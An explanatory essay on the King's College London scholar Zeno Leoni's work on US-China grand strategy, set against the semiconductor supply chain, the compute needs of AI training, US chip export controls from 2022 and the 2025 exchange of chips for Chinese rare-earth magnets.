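# Zeno Leoni on US-China competition over AI and semiconductors

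## Who Zeno Leoni is and what he studies

Zeno Leoni is a scholar of international security at King's College London. He writes about the United States and China, which trade heavily with each other while preparing for the possibility of war. His field is grand strategy, the way a state matches its military, economic and diplomatic means to its main long-term goals. Competition over artificial intelligence (AI), and over the semiconductor chips that AI needs, has become a large part of US-China rivalry. Leoni attributes Washington's difficulty in managing that rivalry to what he calls the economy-security conundrum, in which American business profits from China's growth, but the same growth pays for a Chinese military that worries the Pentagon.

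Zeno Leoni's research interests include American and Chinese grand strategy, empire, and the crisis of the liberal international order, the US-led system of open markets, institutions and alliances that emerged after 1945, according to his King's College London page, *Zeno Leoni*. He is not an AI specialist, and the page lists neither AI nor semiconductors among his interests. *The economy-security conundrum in American grand strategy* (Leoni, 2022) mentions semiconductors in one sentence, as an example of an industry in which the US and Chinese economies are likely to separate, and does not discuss AI. He treats chips as one case of a wider rivalry, and others have to work out much of what his ideas imply for AI.

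### Career

Leoni took his first degree at the University of Macerata in Italy, moved to Britain in 2011 and did a master's in global politics at Birkbeck College. In 2018 he finished a doctorate at King's in international political economy, the study of how states and markets shape one another. It was about President Obama's "pivot to Asia", the decision, announced in 2011, to make the Asia-Pacific a priority. The plan included moving from an even split of naval ships between the Atlantic and the Asia-Pacific to 40% in the Atlantic and 60% in the Asia-Pacific. Leoni examined the policy using a Marxist theory of imperialism. Such theories explain what powerful states do abroad largely by the needs of capital, such as new markets and places to invest.

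Leoni turned to China itself near the end of his doctorate. In the preface to his 2023 book (available on the e-book site YouScribe, 2023), he recalls wanting to know why Americans had become so disappointed with China. He found his answer in the close, nationalistic bond between the Chinese state and the country's strategic industries. He does not connect this to chips there, but it matters for them because if a government treats an industry as an instrument of national power, its rivals have a reason to treat sales to that industry as a security question.

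He has taught at King's since 2017, in the Defence Studies Department, which is based at the UK Defence Academy, the armed forces' college for officers. There he set up a module on China for the Higher Command and Staff Course, whose students are colonels and generals from the "Five Eyes", the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. He recalls a 2018 think-tank report that called the average British military chief "China-blind", and says this lack of interest was a problem across the West, which was interested in China only as a profitable market. He also directs an online master's in international affairs with about six hundred students, and in 2024 he taught at Indonesia's defence university. In *Introducing Dr Zeno Leoni*, a King's College London interview about the master's, he says he particularly enjoys teaching the new cold war alongside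 the perspectives of the Global South.

He also has a post at King's Lau China Institute, where he co-convenes a series of policy briefs called *China in the World*. In the preface he says he deliberately works both for an institution within the US-led bloc's security structures and for one that exists to explain China to outsiders. He hopes this keeps him unbiased, but concedes that there is "something absurd" about claiming to span both worlds as they move apart.

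Sources differ on his titles. King's lists him as a Lecturer, while Leoni (2026), a CV dated 23 February, gives his rank as Assistant Professor, as does NIICE, a think tank in Nepal where he is a visiting fellow. These are British and American names for roughly the same grade. Taobuk's *Zeno Leoni*, a page from the organisers of a Sicilian book festival, calls him "Professor of Strategic Sciences", which neither King's nor his CV supports. Sources also disagree about his role at ITSS Verona, a non-profit association for the study of international security that started in 2018 between London and Verona. King's calls him its Executive Director, but ITSS Verona's *About us* lists him among the founding members as Honorary President and names someone else as director. The association is presumably right about its own officers, and the King's page is out of date elsewhere, since it still describes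 his 2024 book as forthcoming.

### The main works

In order, with the commentary that followed the books:

- 2021: Leoni, in *American grand strategy from Obama to Trump*, finds strategic continuity and tactical change between the two presidents, and argues that the theory of imperialism needs an "operational code", the set of beliefs by which a political elite decides how to act.
- 2022: The article on the economy-security conundrum carries the argument for continuity forward to President Biden.
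- 2023: *Grand Strategy and the Rise of China: Made in America*, a book of about a hundred pages, rests on the claim that nobody can study modern China in isolation from its relationship with the West.
- 2024: Leoni, in *A New Cold War*, describes the US-China relationship as a "marriage of convenience" that may be close to its end, and as a "new type of cold war" in which deterrence and competition work differently from the US-Soviet case.
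- June 2025: *Fortress AUKUS*, an article with Sarah Tzinieris that Security & Defence PLuS's *Zeno Leoni* lists, is about "order-engineering by exclusion". AUKUS is the pact under which Australia, Britain and the United States share nuclear-powered submarines and other advanced military technology.
- November 2025: Leoni (2025), in *What Contemporary International Crises Tell Us About China’s Grand Strategy*, argues that Beijing's ambiguity over Ukraine, Gaza and other crises is a lasting method.
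- Since then: Short pieces for King's deal with President Trump's policy towards Venezuela, the American seizure of the tanker *Skipper*, and COP31, the UN climate conference of November 2026.

Leoni's vocabulary shifts over these years. Imperialism is in the subtitle of his first book, but by 2022 he is arguing mainly with neorealists, scholars who explain foreign policy by the distribution of power among states. He still keeps returning to the same idea, a mismatch between an economy that runs across borders and governments that rule inside them. In 2022 he uses it to explain Washington's trouble with China. In the 2025 commentary he applies it to Beijing, which needs world markets to modernise but distrusts the Western-led system that supplies them. He argues that China therefore contests American military and technological dominance but avoids moves that could wreck the order it depends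 on. He advises Washington to manage this contradiction and stop trying to turn China into either a wholehearted partner or a clear adversary.

Such general advice has drawn criticism. In *Review Essay 101*, the Bucknell University political scientist Zhiqun Zhu (2024) praises the treatment of economic and security interests in Leoni's 2023 book as "particularly informative and insightful", but complains that Leoni does not indicate what exactly Western governments should do. The book recommends retaliating where Beijing restricts freedom and expanding cooperation where Beijing will compromise, but Zhu cannot find the point at which one should give way to the other. This gap matters for chips because an official deciding whether a particular processor may go to a Chinese buyer needs a threshold, and the rule as Zhu reports it does not supply one.

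### Who makes advanced chips

A chip is a small piece of silicon with billions of transistors, switches that pass or block an electric current. The industry has spent decades shrinking transistors because more of the smaller ones fit on a chip and each operation uses less energy.

Most companies that sell advanced AI chips do not manufacture them. Nvidia, in California, designs the processors that most AI developers use. AMD sells competing ones, Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres, and Huawei is the leading Chinese designer. All of these companies rely on specialised design software, a market dominated by two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, and a US-based arm of Germany's Siemens.

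The finished design goes to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other firms. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes Nvidia's leading AI chips and most of the world's most advanced processors. Only Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States work near the same level. China's largest foundry, SMIC, trails them. An AI processor also needs stacks of very fast memory beside it, nearly all of which comes from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

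The foundries in turn depend on their toolmakers. The hardest step is lithography, which prints the circuit pattern onto the silicon with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, which has a very short wavelength, and only ASML in the Netherlands sells machines that use it. Inside such a machine, a laser hits droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. Each droplet becomes a plasma that gives off light at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and mirrors made by Zeiss in Germany carry the light to a patterned mask and then to a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Chemical treatment and etching turn the exposed pattern into physical structure before the factory adds the next of dozens of layers. Older machines use light of 193 nanometres. A foundry can still print very small features with them by exposing the same layer several times, as SMIC has done, but this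 is slower and produces more faulty chips.

There are so few firms partly because a leading-edge factory costs upwards of $20 billion and a single extreme ultraviolet machine costs well over $100 million. Experience probably matters as much. A foundry learns to raise its yield, the share of chips that work, by making enormous numbers of them. The company with the most orders therefore improves fastest, wins the next round of orders and can pay for the next generation of equipment. ASML needed roughly two decades to get its machines from research to mass production, and its biggest customers helped fund the work. A newcomer has to match this investment and experience while the leaders continue to improve.

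The resulting chain runs through California, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan (a major source of chemicals and tools) and the Netherlands. All of these places are in the United States or the territory of its allies and partners, but Beijing claims Taiwan as its own. Taiwan appears in Leoni's 2023 book as a matter of sovereignty. Zhu quotes his advice that Western governments "avoid picking fights over issues China does not intend to negotiate on", but Taiwan's role in making chips makes that advice harder to follow.

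### Why AI depends on them

Current AI models are very large sets of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers to improve the model's outputs. Nearly all the work is multiplication and addition on big tables of numbers. Each calculation is simple and most can run at the same time, so a processor that does thousands in parallel is far better suited to the job than the general-purpose chip in a laptop.

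Engineers estimate the size of the task with a rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the word fragments in the training text. For each parameter and each token, training takes about two operations to make the prediction (one multiplication and one addition) and about four more to work out the correction. Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Nvidia's H100, the leading chip of that period, had a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, of which a large training run might use 40%. At that rate, one H100 would have needed nearly 2,900 years. Meta used up to 16,000 of them, which brings the estimate down to a little over two months.

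Running a finished model takes far less arithmetic per token, about two operations per parameter, but the operator has to repeat that arithmetic for every token the model reads or writes, for every user. The chip also has to keep fetching parameters from memory, and the speed of that memory often limits how fast the model runs, so the Korean memory makers matter almost as much as the foundries.

A developer can still build AI on weaker chips by using more of them, but this requires more electricity and more connections between chips, and it leads to more breakdowns. Losing access to the best hardware therefore makes AI development more expensive. How much more depends on how far behind the substitutes are and how many of them the country can make.

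Governments use export controls to ban the sale of listed goods and technology abroad or to require a license for it. Officials typically set a technical limit, such as a processing speed, and a company that wants to sell anything above it must apply for permission. In *Economy and national security*, von Daniels places these controls among the coercive economic tools that Washington increasingly uses against China, along with tariffs, financial sanctions and limits on investment. Some of these tools also apply to companies in third countries. This is essential for chips, because a ban on American sales would achieve little if Dutch, Japanese and Korean firms could fill the orders.

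Such controls can be part of a broader policy of decoupling, the deliberate reduction of economic ties with another country. Selective decoupling limits this to chosen industries. Its advocates usually appeal to "economic security", an imprecise term. According to the Lau China Institute's *Economic security in practice* (2025), a paper in the series that Leoni co-convenes, people use it to mean protection against coercion, resilience to shocks of every kind, industrial policy, or the use of one's own economic strength to deter others. A chip ban might help with deterrence while reducing resilience.

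Leoni views decoupling more favourably than his critical account of American power might suggest. In the preface available on YouScribe, he argues that interdependence between China and the West has become a source of tension, and that having less of it "might bring some stability". This contrasts with a long liberal tradition which holds that trade restrains conflict. He foresees a possible "Iron Curtain 2.0", a finer-grained divide than the one in the Cold War, and says that ordinary citizens will find the process costly and painful.

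## Economic and security interests in US strategy towards China

Trade can make two countries richer but leave one of them less safe. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign policy, this is because economic success means absolute gain, while security depends on a country's strength relative to its rivals. Suppose that trade adds 1% a year to American output and 3% to Chinese output. Both countries gain, so an economist would recommend it. But if each government spends a fixed share of output on its armed forces, China's military budget will grow by nearly half relative to America's over twenty years.

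Leoni's economy-security conundrum is a version of this old problem, and Leoni explains why it is unusually bad for the United States. The explanation begins with the liberal international order, which Leoni calls "Janus-faced" because it combines a borderless economy with territorial governments. For example, an American company can build a factory in Shenzhen because costs are low there, but the US government has to worry about who else learns from the factory.

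The United States built this order and did more than any other country to open markets. When President Nixon approached Beijing in the early 1970s, he wanted to isolate the Soviet Union, but Leoni also finds a longer-term aim of opening China to global capitalism in the writings of Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the commercial motive became the main one, and in 2000 President Clinton urged Congress to support China's entry into the World Trade Organization. From the late 1990s to the end of the 2010s, Chinese military spending grew more than 15-fold while American spending doubled. China's increase was so large partly because it started from very little, and in 2019 the United States still spent about three times as much as China.

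Japan and Germany also grew with American help and competed with American industry. But they are treaty allies, so when Toyota took customers from General Motors, it did not strengthen a potential enemy. China is outside the alliance system, and its economy is very large and deeply tied to everyone else's. The United States therefore has to contain a country whose growth it profits from. Leoni is probably right to put so much weight on alliances, though Japan's alliance with the United States only limited their trade disputes and did not prevent them. In 1987, President Reagan put 100% tariffs on about $300 million worth of Japanese electronics in a dispute over chips.

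Leoni acknowledges that economic and security interests overlap more than the word "conundrum" suggests, because governments help create cross-border networks and can use them for their own purposes. He adds that much of the conflict takes place inside democracies, between businesses and defence ministries. He also places US policy on a spectrum, with Washington putting security first for most of the Cold War and commerce first in the 1990s. Zhu, in his H-Diplo review, gives an example from November 2023, when President Biden and Xi Jinping met in San Francisco and spent hours discussing military dialogue, the governance of AI and other security questions. Xi then spoke at a reception where more than 300 American executives, officials and others welcomed him warmly.

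### Obama, Trump and Biden

According to Leoni, the last three US presidents before 2025 all wanted either to make China follow free-market rules or to separate it from the West, especially in strategic industries, though their methods differed.

Obama's main instrument was the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), a trade agreement among twelve Pacific countries that did not include China. World Trade Organization negotiations had stalled, partly because China and others opposed what Washington wanted, so Obama tried to set the rules in a smaller group. The agreement had strict transparency requirements for state-owned companies. These could not bind China directly, but they would have governed trade among many of its neighbours, and China would have had to accept them to join. Leoni thinks the aim was to encourage reform inside China and draw its companies into open competition, where American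 technology firms do well. Beijing also uses state companies in its foreign policy, so rules that restrained them would have reduced its power abroad. He believes the TPP could have struck a good balance between economic and security interests, but Congress never ratified it, and Trump withdrew in January 2017.

In 2018 Trump announced 25% tariffs on about 1,102 categories of Chinese goods, covering $50 billion worth of trade. His officials chose products from industries that Beijing was promoting under "Made in China 2025", its plan to lead in advanced manufacturing, including aerospace, robotics, industrial machinery, new materials, cars and information technology. The first tariffs took effect on 6 July, and Trump threatened more if China retaliated, which it did. Leoni sees the bilateral approach as the weakness, because a tariff on one country has limited effect when production runs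 through many. A company can move its final assembly to Vietnam and still buy Chinese parts. The two governments signed a "Phase One" deal in 2020 but left Chinese industrial subsidies for a Phase Two deal, which they never reached.

Biden tried to work through allies. In February 2021 he ordered a review of American supply chains, and the officials in charge recommended "friend-shoring", or keeping production of key goods in friendly countries. He then launched an infrastructure programme with the other G7 countries, first called Build Back Better World and later the Partnership for Global Infrastructure and Investment. In 2022 he launched the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework, which covered digital trade, supply chains and clean energy. Leoni uses the Henry Jackson Society's term "positive decoupling" for this approach. The think tank proposed that the West accept some dependence on China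 for existing products and focus on technologies that China does not yet dominate.

The infrastructure programme depended on private money that might not arrive. The Indo-Pacific framework did not lower tariffs, so it did not offer Asian governments the access to American customers that many wanted. A later president could also end it with an executive order. Allies would need to believe they could replace the income they lost by trading less with China. Leoni calls the framework a "lame duck", but he also describes both initiatives as a sophisticated evolution in American policy, which seems generous.

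The TPP fits Leoni's theory less well than it first appears to. Much of American big business supported the agreement, and so did the Pentagon. Obama's defence secretary, Ash Carter, said it was as important to him as another aircraft carrier. Economic and security interests, as Leoni defines them, both favoured the agreement, but it still failed because many voters and politicians in both parties blamed earlier trade deals for lost jobs. Biden left market access out of his framework for much the same reason. Leoni recognises this result when he says American institutions could not accept an economic burden for geopolitical aims. But workers who fear imports are neither the companies that profit from China nor the officials who worry about its navy, and his conundrum does not obviously account for them.

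### What Leoni takes from realists and Marxists

The 2022 article is partly an argument with Barry Posen, Stephen Walt and John Mearsheimer, three prominent American neorealists. They hold that since the Cold War the United States has pursued "liberal hegemony", using its dominance to spread liberal values around the world, and that this has reduced its power and led it into avoidable conflicts. All three want it to do less, and Walt and Mearsheimer favour "offshore balancing", which would bring most American troops home and rely more on others to check rising powers, as E-International Relations' *Review* of the book *America Abroad* explains.

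Leoni agrees that liberal hegemony reduced America's relative power, though he thinks the strategy served the United States very well for decades. He attributes the decline mainly to trade and investment, which affects the remedy. Closing bases should help if the problem is military overstretch, but Washington could bring every soldier home and still contribute to a rival's rise by integrating it into the world economy.

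Leoni exaggerates how much the neorealists missed. Mearsheimer argued as early as 2001 that engagement with China was a mistake and that the United States should want Chinese growth to slow. Leoni adds an explanation of why Washington pursued engagement anyway, which he developed from Marxist theories of imperialism.

Those theories date from the years around the First World War. The German socialist Karl Kautsky thought the capitalist powers might exploit the rest of the world together without fighting one another. Lenin replied that no such agreement could last, because countries grow at different speeds and any division of the world would soon stop matching their relative strength. His colleague Nikolai Bukharin observed that companies that expand abroad still turn to their own governments for protection, so an international economy can increase national rivalry. Leoni (2021), in *A Marxist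 Theory of International Relations*, a chapter of his first book, sees Lenin's point about uneven growth as an early form of the realist argument about the balance of power.

Kenneth Waltz, the founder of neorealism, dismissed Lenin's theory as "reductionist" because it explained conflict between states by their internal economies. Leoni partly agrees, saying that Marxists have tended to treat all capitalist states alike and to neglect the politicians who make the decisions. He finds the geographer David Harvey more useful. In 2003 Harvey described imperialism as two "logics" in tension, in which capitalists go wherever there is profit while leaders try to increase the power of their own state. The historian Robert Brenner complained that Harvey never explained why the two should conflict. Leoni replies that American policymakers face this conflict when they deal with China, and he calls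 it the economy-security conundrum.

In Leoni's own version, leaders cannot act against business for long, because they need economic growth to pay for national power. But they are also responsible for a whole country and have to deal with rivals, which gives them some room to choose. How they use it depends on their worldview. Leoni proposes an "operational code" that would set out a leader's beliefs about the international order, capitalism, power and America's role. His example of a president putting geopolitics ahead of business is Trump's tariffs, which part of the American business class fought. His claim that strategy stays constant while policy changes comes from this model, in which economic pressure and rivalry create the problem leaders face and their beliefs shape the response.

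Leoni applies similar ideas to China in his 2023 book, *Grand Strategy and the Rise of China*. Its publisher says he interprets the country's rise through "uneven and combined development", the theory that late developers take advanced methods from abroad and join them to their own older institutions. In 2021 he had found this school too broad to explain particular foreign policy decisions, though that matters less when the subject is a whole country's rise. Zhu agrees with Leoni that China is still trying to reconcile Confucianism, communism and capitalism, but objects that he does not discuss whether China could change for the better. If it could, Western governments would have an alternative to living with the conundrum. They could keep up enough pressure to encourage liberalisation without provoking a nationalist reaction.

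### A cold war between trading partners

In *A New Cold War*, Leoni (2024) moves from Washington's dilemma to the US-China relationship as a whole. Many scholars doubt that the term "cold war" fits two countries that trade so much. US goods trade with China was about $690 billion in 2022, while US trade with the Soviet Union never exceeded a few billion dollars a year.

Leoni's answer depends on what a cold war is. In the book's second chapter, *Coopetition in International Relations and the New Cold War*, Leoni (2025) says that even in the original Cold War, intense competition existed alongside restraint and some cooperation, which kept it from becoming a shooting war. Washington and Moscow built thousands of nuclear warheads but also negotiated limits on them. He adds that cold war rivals act within large international structures, such as alliance blocs, multilateral institutions and the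 world economy, and that their actions could change the whole system. The last condition seems to exclude a regional stand-off like the one between India and Pakistan.

Leoni uses the term "coopetition" to express this in the language of international relations theory. The word is common in business studies, where it describes companies like Samsung, which sells screens to Apple and competes with it in phones. If cooperation is part of what defines a cold war, then trade between the United States and China is no longer a reason to avoid calling their rivalry one.

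Leoni's definition is broad, though. Before 1914, Britain was one of Germany's best customers while the two countries were racing to build battleships. By Leoni's criteria, they seem to have been in a cold war until they went to war. The definition identifies relationships in which something restrains conflict, but it does not measure how strong that restraint is.

Leoni's other phrase, the "marriage of convenience", helps a little here because it points to each side's reasons for staying. At first these included a common enemy, the Soviet Union. Washington also wanted markets, and Beijing wanted foreign capital and technology to modernise. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and the commercial reasons have weakened as Chinese companies have become competitors. On this reading, one would judge how close the marriage is to ending by what each country would still lose by leaving, and the volume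 of trade is only a rough measure of that.

Lizzi (2026), in *A New Cold War or a Weaponised Stalemate?*, a review in *The International Spectator*, calls Leoni's book thought-provoking and approves of its use of both the historical Cold War and the general concept. The review's title suggests another name for the relationship, and "stalemate" may suit a rivalry in which each side can hurt the other but neither can win. Klimentov, Leoni and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the New Cold War*, distinguish three uses of the phrase, as an analogy with the past, a general concept and a historical process. Leoni's book mainly treats it as a concept. This protects him from the objection that China is unlike the Soviet Union, but it also means he cannot assume that this rivalry will end as the last one did.

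In his November 2025 commentary, Leoni traces Beijing's mixed feelings about the Western-led order to the nineteenth-century Opium Wars, and calls the resulting policy selective engagement. Over Ukraine, Beijing criticised NATO's expansion and called for diplomacy, but he says it did not send Russia weapons. Washington has complained about machine tools and electronics that Russian arms factories can use. Over Gaza, Beijing called for a permanent ceasefire but made little effort to bring one about. Leoni thinks this ambiguity can be stabilising, because a government that avoids commitments in a crisis is less likely to confront Washington over it.

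Leoni expects China to stay cautious even as its capabilities grow. Rush Doshi, who worked on China in Biden's White House, disagrees. His book is subtitled "China's Grand Strategy to Displace American Order" (Council on Foreign Relations, *A Review of Rush Doshi’s “The Long Game”*), and he argues that Beijing has become more ambitious each time it concluded that American power was declining. China's restraint over Ukraine fits either view, since a patient challenger would also avoid a premature fight. However, Leoni had written in his 2022 article that growth allowed China to act more assertively from the late 2010s, which gives Doshi's view some support.

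### Does the strategy stay the same?

Leoni's claim that American strategy stays constant while policies change is difficult to test. In 2022 he described the constant as an effort to discipline China or isolate it, so pressing China to reform and cutting it off both count as continuity. A year earlier he had described the constant differently, arguing that Obama and Trump were both pursuing offshore balancing. These might be parts of one strategy, but offshore balancing is about where to put American forces, while disciplining or isolating China is about markets.

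There is good evidence for continuity from Trump to Biden. Biden kept Trump's tariffs on China and raised several in 2024, including the one on electric cars, which rose to 100%. Patrick Porter, writing for the Cato Institute in 2018, called talk of Trump overturning American statecraft "hyperbolic" and thought orthodox grand strategy was quietly prevailing.

The change from Obama to Trump is harder to fit into Leoni's account. Until the end of his presidency, Obama was negotiating an investment treaty with Beijing that would have given American and Chinese companies more access to each other's markets. *Trump and the Remaking of American Grand Strategy*, by van Apeldoorn, Veselinovič and de Graaff (2023), directly contradicts Leoni by arguing that Trump abandoned "Open Door Globalism", the long-standing policy of expanding American business by opening markets everywhere and building institutions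 to keep them open. Stokes (2018) also saw more than a change of tactics. In his view, by rejecting the TPP, trying to reverse the North American trade agreement and warning allies, the United States was questioning why it should keep bearing the burden of stabilising the world. *From the Obama Doctrine to America First* dates the erosion of Washington's consensus earlier, and treats Obama's preference for "leading from behind" as a moderate challenge to it from within the elite.

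These scholars are partly studying different things. Leoni compares policies towards China, while van Apeldoorn and colleagues look at the American approach to the world economy, where Trump's tariffs on allies matter as much as those on Beijing. Both accounts could be right, in which case Washington's suspicion of China outlasted its commitment to the order that Leoni says produced the conundrum. Even on China alone, though, Leoni describes decoupling as a "crescendo" from Obama to Biden, when the aim seems to have changed as well as the method. Obama mostly hoped to change China from inside the world economy, while Biden mostly planned for a China that would not change.

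The 1990s also pose a problem for a structural explanation. The tension between open markets and territorial states existed then, yet Washington responded by helping China join the World Trade Organization. Something else must have moved Washington along the spectrum, and the obvious candidate is the neorealist one, China's growing power.

The clearest evidence against Leoni's claim of continuity would be a president who stopped asking China to reform and also let China's strategic industries buy advanced American technology. Trump's second term comes closer to this than any earlier presidency. Leoni himself suggested in November 2025 that Trump might be managing the contradictions in the relationship more than Biden had, though he thought it too soon to tell and noted that no official China strategy had appeared. The next month, the White House published a National Security Strategy that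 said it had been a mistake to believe that trade would bring China into a rules-based order, and proposed balanced trade in non-sensitive goods. This gives up on reform but keeps sensitive trade separate, so Leoni can still claim continuity. In the same month, however, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 AI processors to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue. A single exception could be a bargaining tactic, but if such sales became normal, it would be hard to say that Washington was still pursuing either reform or separation.

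## Semiconductors, export controls and selective decoupling

In his 2022 article, Leoni forecast that the United States would keep decoupling from China, but in a "highly selective" way, and mentioned semiconductors only briefly, as an example. He did not analyse the export controls that the US Commerce Department issued on 7 October 2022, a few weeks before the article came out, although they were the biggest step yet towards the separation he expected.

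The forecast about chips was fairly safe. Washington had put Huawei on a list of restricted buyers in May 2019, and a year later it stopped foreign foundries from using American tools to make chips Huawei had designed. "Highly selective" was riskier, because it implies that most trade would continue while a few industries separated. In 2025 something close to the reverse happened. US-China goods trade fell by 29%, from about $582 billion to about $415 billion, largely because of tariffs, while Washington began to relax its limits on AI chips. Some of the missing trade probably went through countries like Vietnam, which would make the real fall smaller.

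### Weaponised interdependence

Leoni's later work uses an idea from the American political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. *Weaponised Interdependence* (2019) looked at whole networks, whereas earlier scholars had mostly studied trade between pairs of countries and asked which would suffer more if it stopped. Newcomers to a network usually connect to whoever is already well connected, so a few hubs end up carrying most of the traffic. A government can exploit a hub if it has legal authority over it and the domestic institutions to use that authority. It can gather information that passes through the hub (the "panopticon effect") and shut an adversary out (the "chokepoint effect"). The paper's main examples were the internet and SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange international payments. When SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012, Iran could not solve the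 problem by joining a rival system, because nearly everyone it wanted to pay used SWIFT.

Chipmaking has hubs too, and many are outside the United States. The US government regulates these through the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to some goods made abroad with American technology. TSMC uses American tools and software, so it needs American permission to make advanced chips for Huawei.

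The fourth chapter of Leoni's *A New Cold War*, "Between Competition and Restraint", is about how weaponised interdependence affects US-China relations. In the sixth chapter, *Back to Bloc Politics*, Leoni (2025) recalls finding several factors of competition and restraint in the economic relationship, with areas of stability and potential instability.

Mutual dependence can produce both because each country is exposed to the other. A government thinking about a new export control might reason roughly like this:

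restrict if S > L + p × R

Here S is the security gain from the control, L is the income lost by companies in the country imposing it, p is the chance that the other country retaliates and R is the damage if it does. When only one country controls a chokepoint, R is small and the main cost is lost sales. Once the other country also controls one, a control with a modest security benefit may no longer be worth imposing. The Belfer Center's *Introducing New Paper Weaponized Interdependence* applies this reasoning to Europe, which could build up its own means of coercion to make Washington "think twice".

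*Managing Sino-American interdependence*, from Asialink, an Australian centre for engagement with Asia, compares the US-China economic relationship to mutually assured destruction, while conceding that the stakes are lower. A more important difference for chips is that a country cut off from a supplier learns to find another, whereas it cannot adapt to a nuclear strike in this way. Economic threats therefore lose force with use, and sometimes as soon as the other side takes them seriously.

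### The controls of 2022 to 2024

Until about a decade ago, export controls were a specialised branch of arms control, according to China Kennisnetwerk (2026), a research network that the Dutch government funds. The October 2022 rules applied them to a whole field of computing. In a speech that September, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead of China was no longer enough and that in some technologies the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible".

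The rules covered chips, chipmaking tools and the work of American citizens at advanced Chinese factories. Officials scored each chip by multiplying the trillions of operations it could do each second by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on. Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scored 4,992. The limit was 4,800, but it applied only to chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the H800, which matched its best processor's speed but had slower links to other chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used 2,048 H800s to train the model that made it famous. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the condition about links, and Nvidia designed a much slower chip, the H20, to fit under the new limit.

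| Nvidia chip | Processing score | Treatment of sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | Licence needed from October 2022 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | Allowed until April 2025, then licensed from that summer |
| H200 | about 15,800 | Case-by-case licensing from January 2026 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | Above the limit in the January 2026 rule |

The H20 chip was better than its score suggests, because its fast memory makes it well suited to running trained models. In December 2024, the US restricted sales of this type of memory to China, along with 24 more types of chipmaking equipment, and added 140 organisations to its list of restricted buyers.

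In *Sanctions when Sanctions Fail*, Leoni, Qureshi and Watson Parcels give a general account of decoupling that would cover these rules. The chapter appears in Kirkham (2024), *The Routledge Handbook of the Political Economy of Sanctions*, though Leoni's CV dates it to 2023. They argue that decoupling is an extreme tool, for use when other economic persuasion or coercion has failed. In their view, Biden made it more sophisticated, but it had been developing for ten years, beginning with Obama's idea for the Trans-Pacific Partnership, and it has become ingrained in American economic policy towards China.

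The order of events fits the first argument, because Washington tried a trade agreement, then tariffs, then the chip controls. But Sullivan's reason for the controls was that computing had become too important to national power for the old approach, so he would presumably have wanted them even if the tariffs had worked. If so, the controls were preventive, and a Chinese concession on subsidies or market access would not have removed the reason for them.

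It is also unclear how selective the controls were. Sullivan called the policy "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies. *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence*, from the American institute Asia Society, concludes that the yard has grown to include advanced computing, chips, chipmaking tools, AI, biotechnology and green technology, along with whole supply chains.

### Chips for minerals

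China's chokepoint is in minerals. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets for cars, missiles and jet engines, and it produces nearly all new gallium, which some radar and communications chips require. China dominates because it has the refineries, many of the patents and a tolerance for the pollution, not because the ores are especially scarce. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces this position to a long effort since Deng Xiaoping's time to bring mining, processing and exports under central control.

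In August 2023, ten months after the first big American chip controls, Beijing began requiring licences for exports of gallium and germanium. Washington still tightened its chip controls that October and again on 2 December 2024. The next day Beijing banned the sale of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. On 4 February 2025 it answered new American tariffs with export restrictions on tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, indium and some molybdenum products. Kardon and McBride (2025), in *Rocks vs. Chips*, point out that Beijing also tried to stop third countries from re-exporting the minerals to America, copying the way American law applies abroad.

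The exchange became serious in April. Two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, Beijing required licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Five days later Washington told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. On 12 May the two governments agreed in Geneva to cut their tariffs for ninety days. According to a Chinese trade expert's account in Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert*, the Commerce Department issued guidance the next day that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world would break American export rules. Later that month the department restricted sales of chip design software to China.

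China, meanwhile, was exporting very few magnets. The United States received 46 tonnes in May 2025, 93% less than a year before, and Ford had to close its Chicago car factory for a week. Companies that applied for licences complained that Chinese officials wanted details of their products and customers. Such demands let Beijing use its control of supply to gather information, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect.

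Negotiators agreed a framework in London on 9 and 10 June. Washington lifted the software restrictions in early July, and magnet shipments to the United States had already risen to 353 tonnes in June. In mid-July Nvidia said that it would get licences for the H20. Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said publicly that the chip had been part of the deal on magnets. This was a break with earlier administrations, which had insisted that export controls were a matter of national security and not open to negotiation. In Foreign Affairs' *The Weaponized World Economy*, Farrell and Newman called the June deal the real start of the age of weaponised interdependence, with the United States learning what it is like to have its own methods used against it.

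Both sides soon tightened their controls again. On 29 September Washington extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its list. On 9 October Beijing announced that foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to supply rare earths produced in China or processed abroad with Chinese technology, as Chatham House's *China’s new restrictions on rare earth exports send a stark warning* explains. Some foreign products would have needed a licence if Chinese rare earths made up just 0.1% of their value. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff and controls on "critical software". Geopolitechs' *Rare Earth, Software and Nexperia* warned that this category might go far beyond chip design programs. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, and each side suspended its newest rules for a year, though China kept the licensing requirements it had introduced in April.

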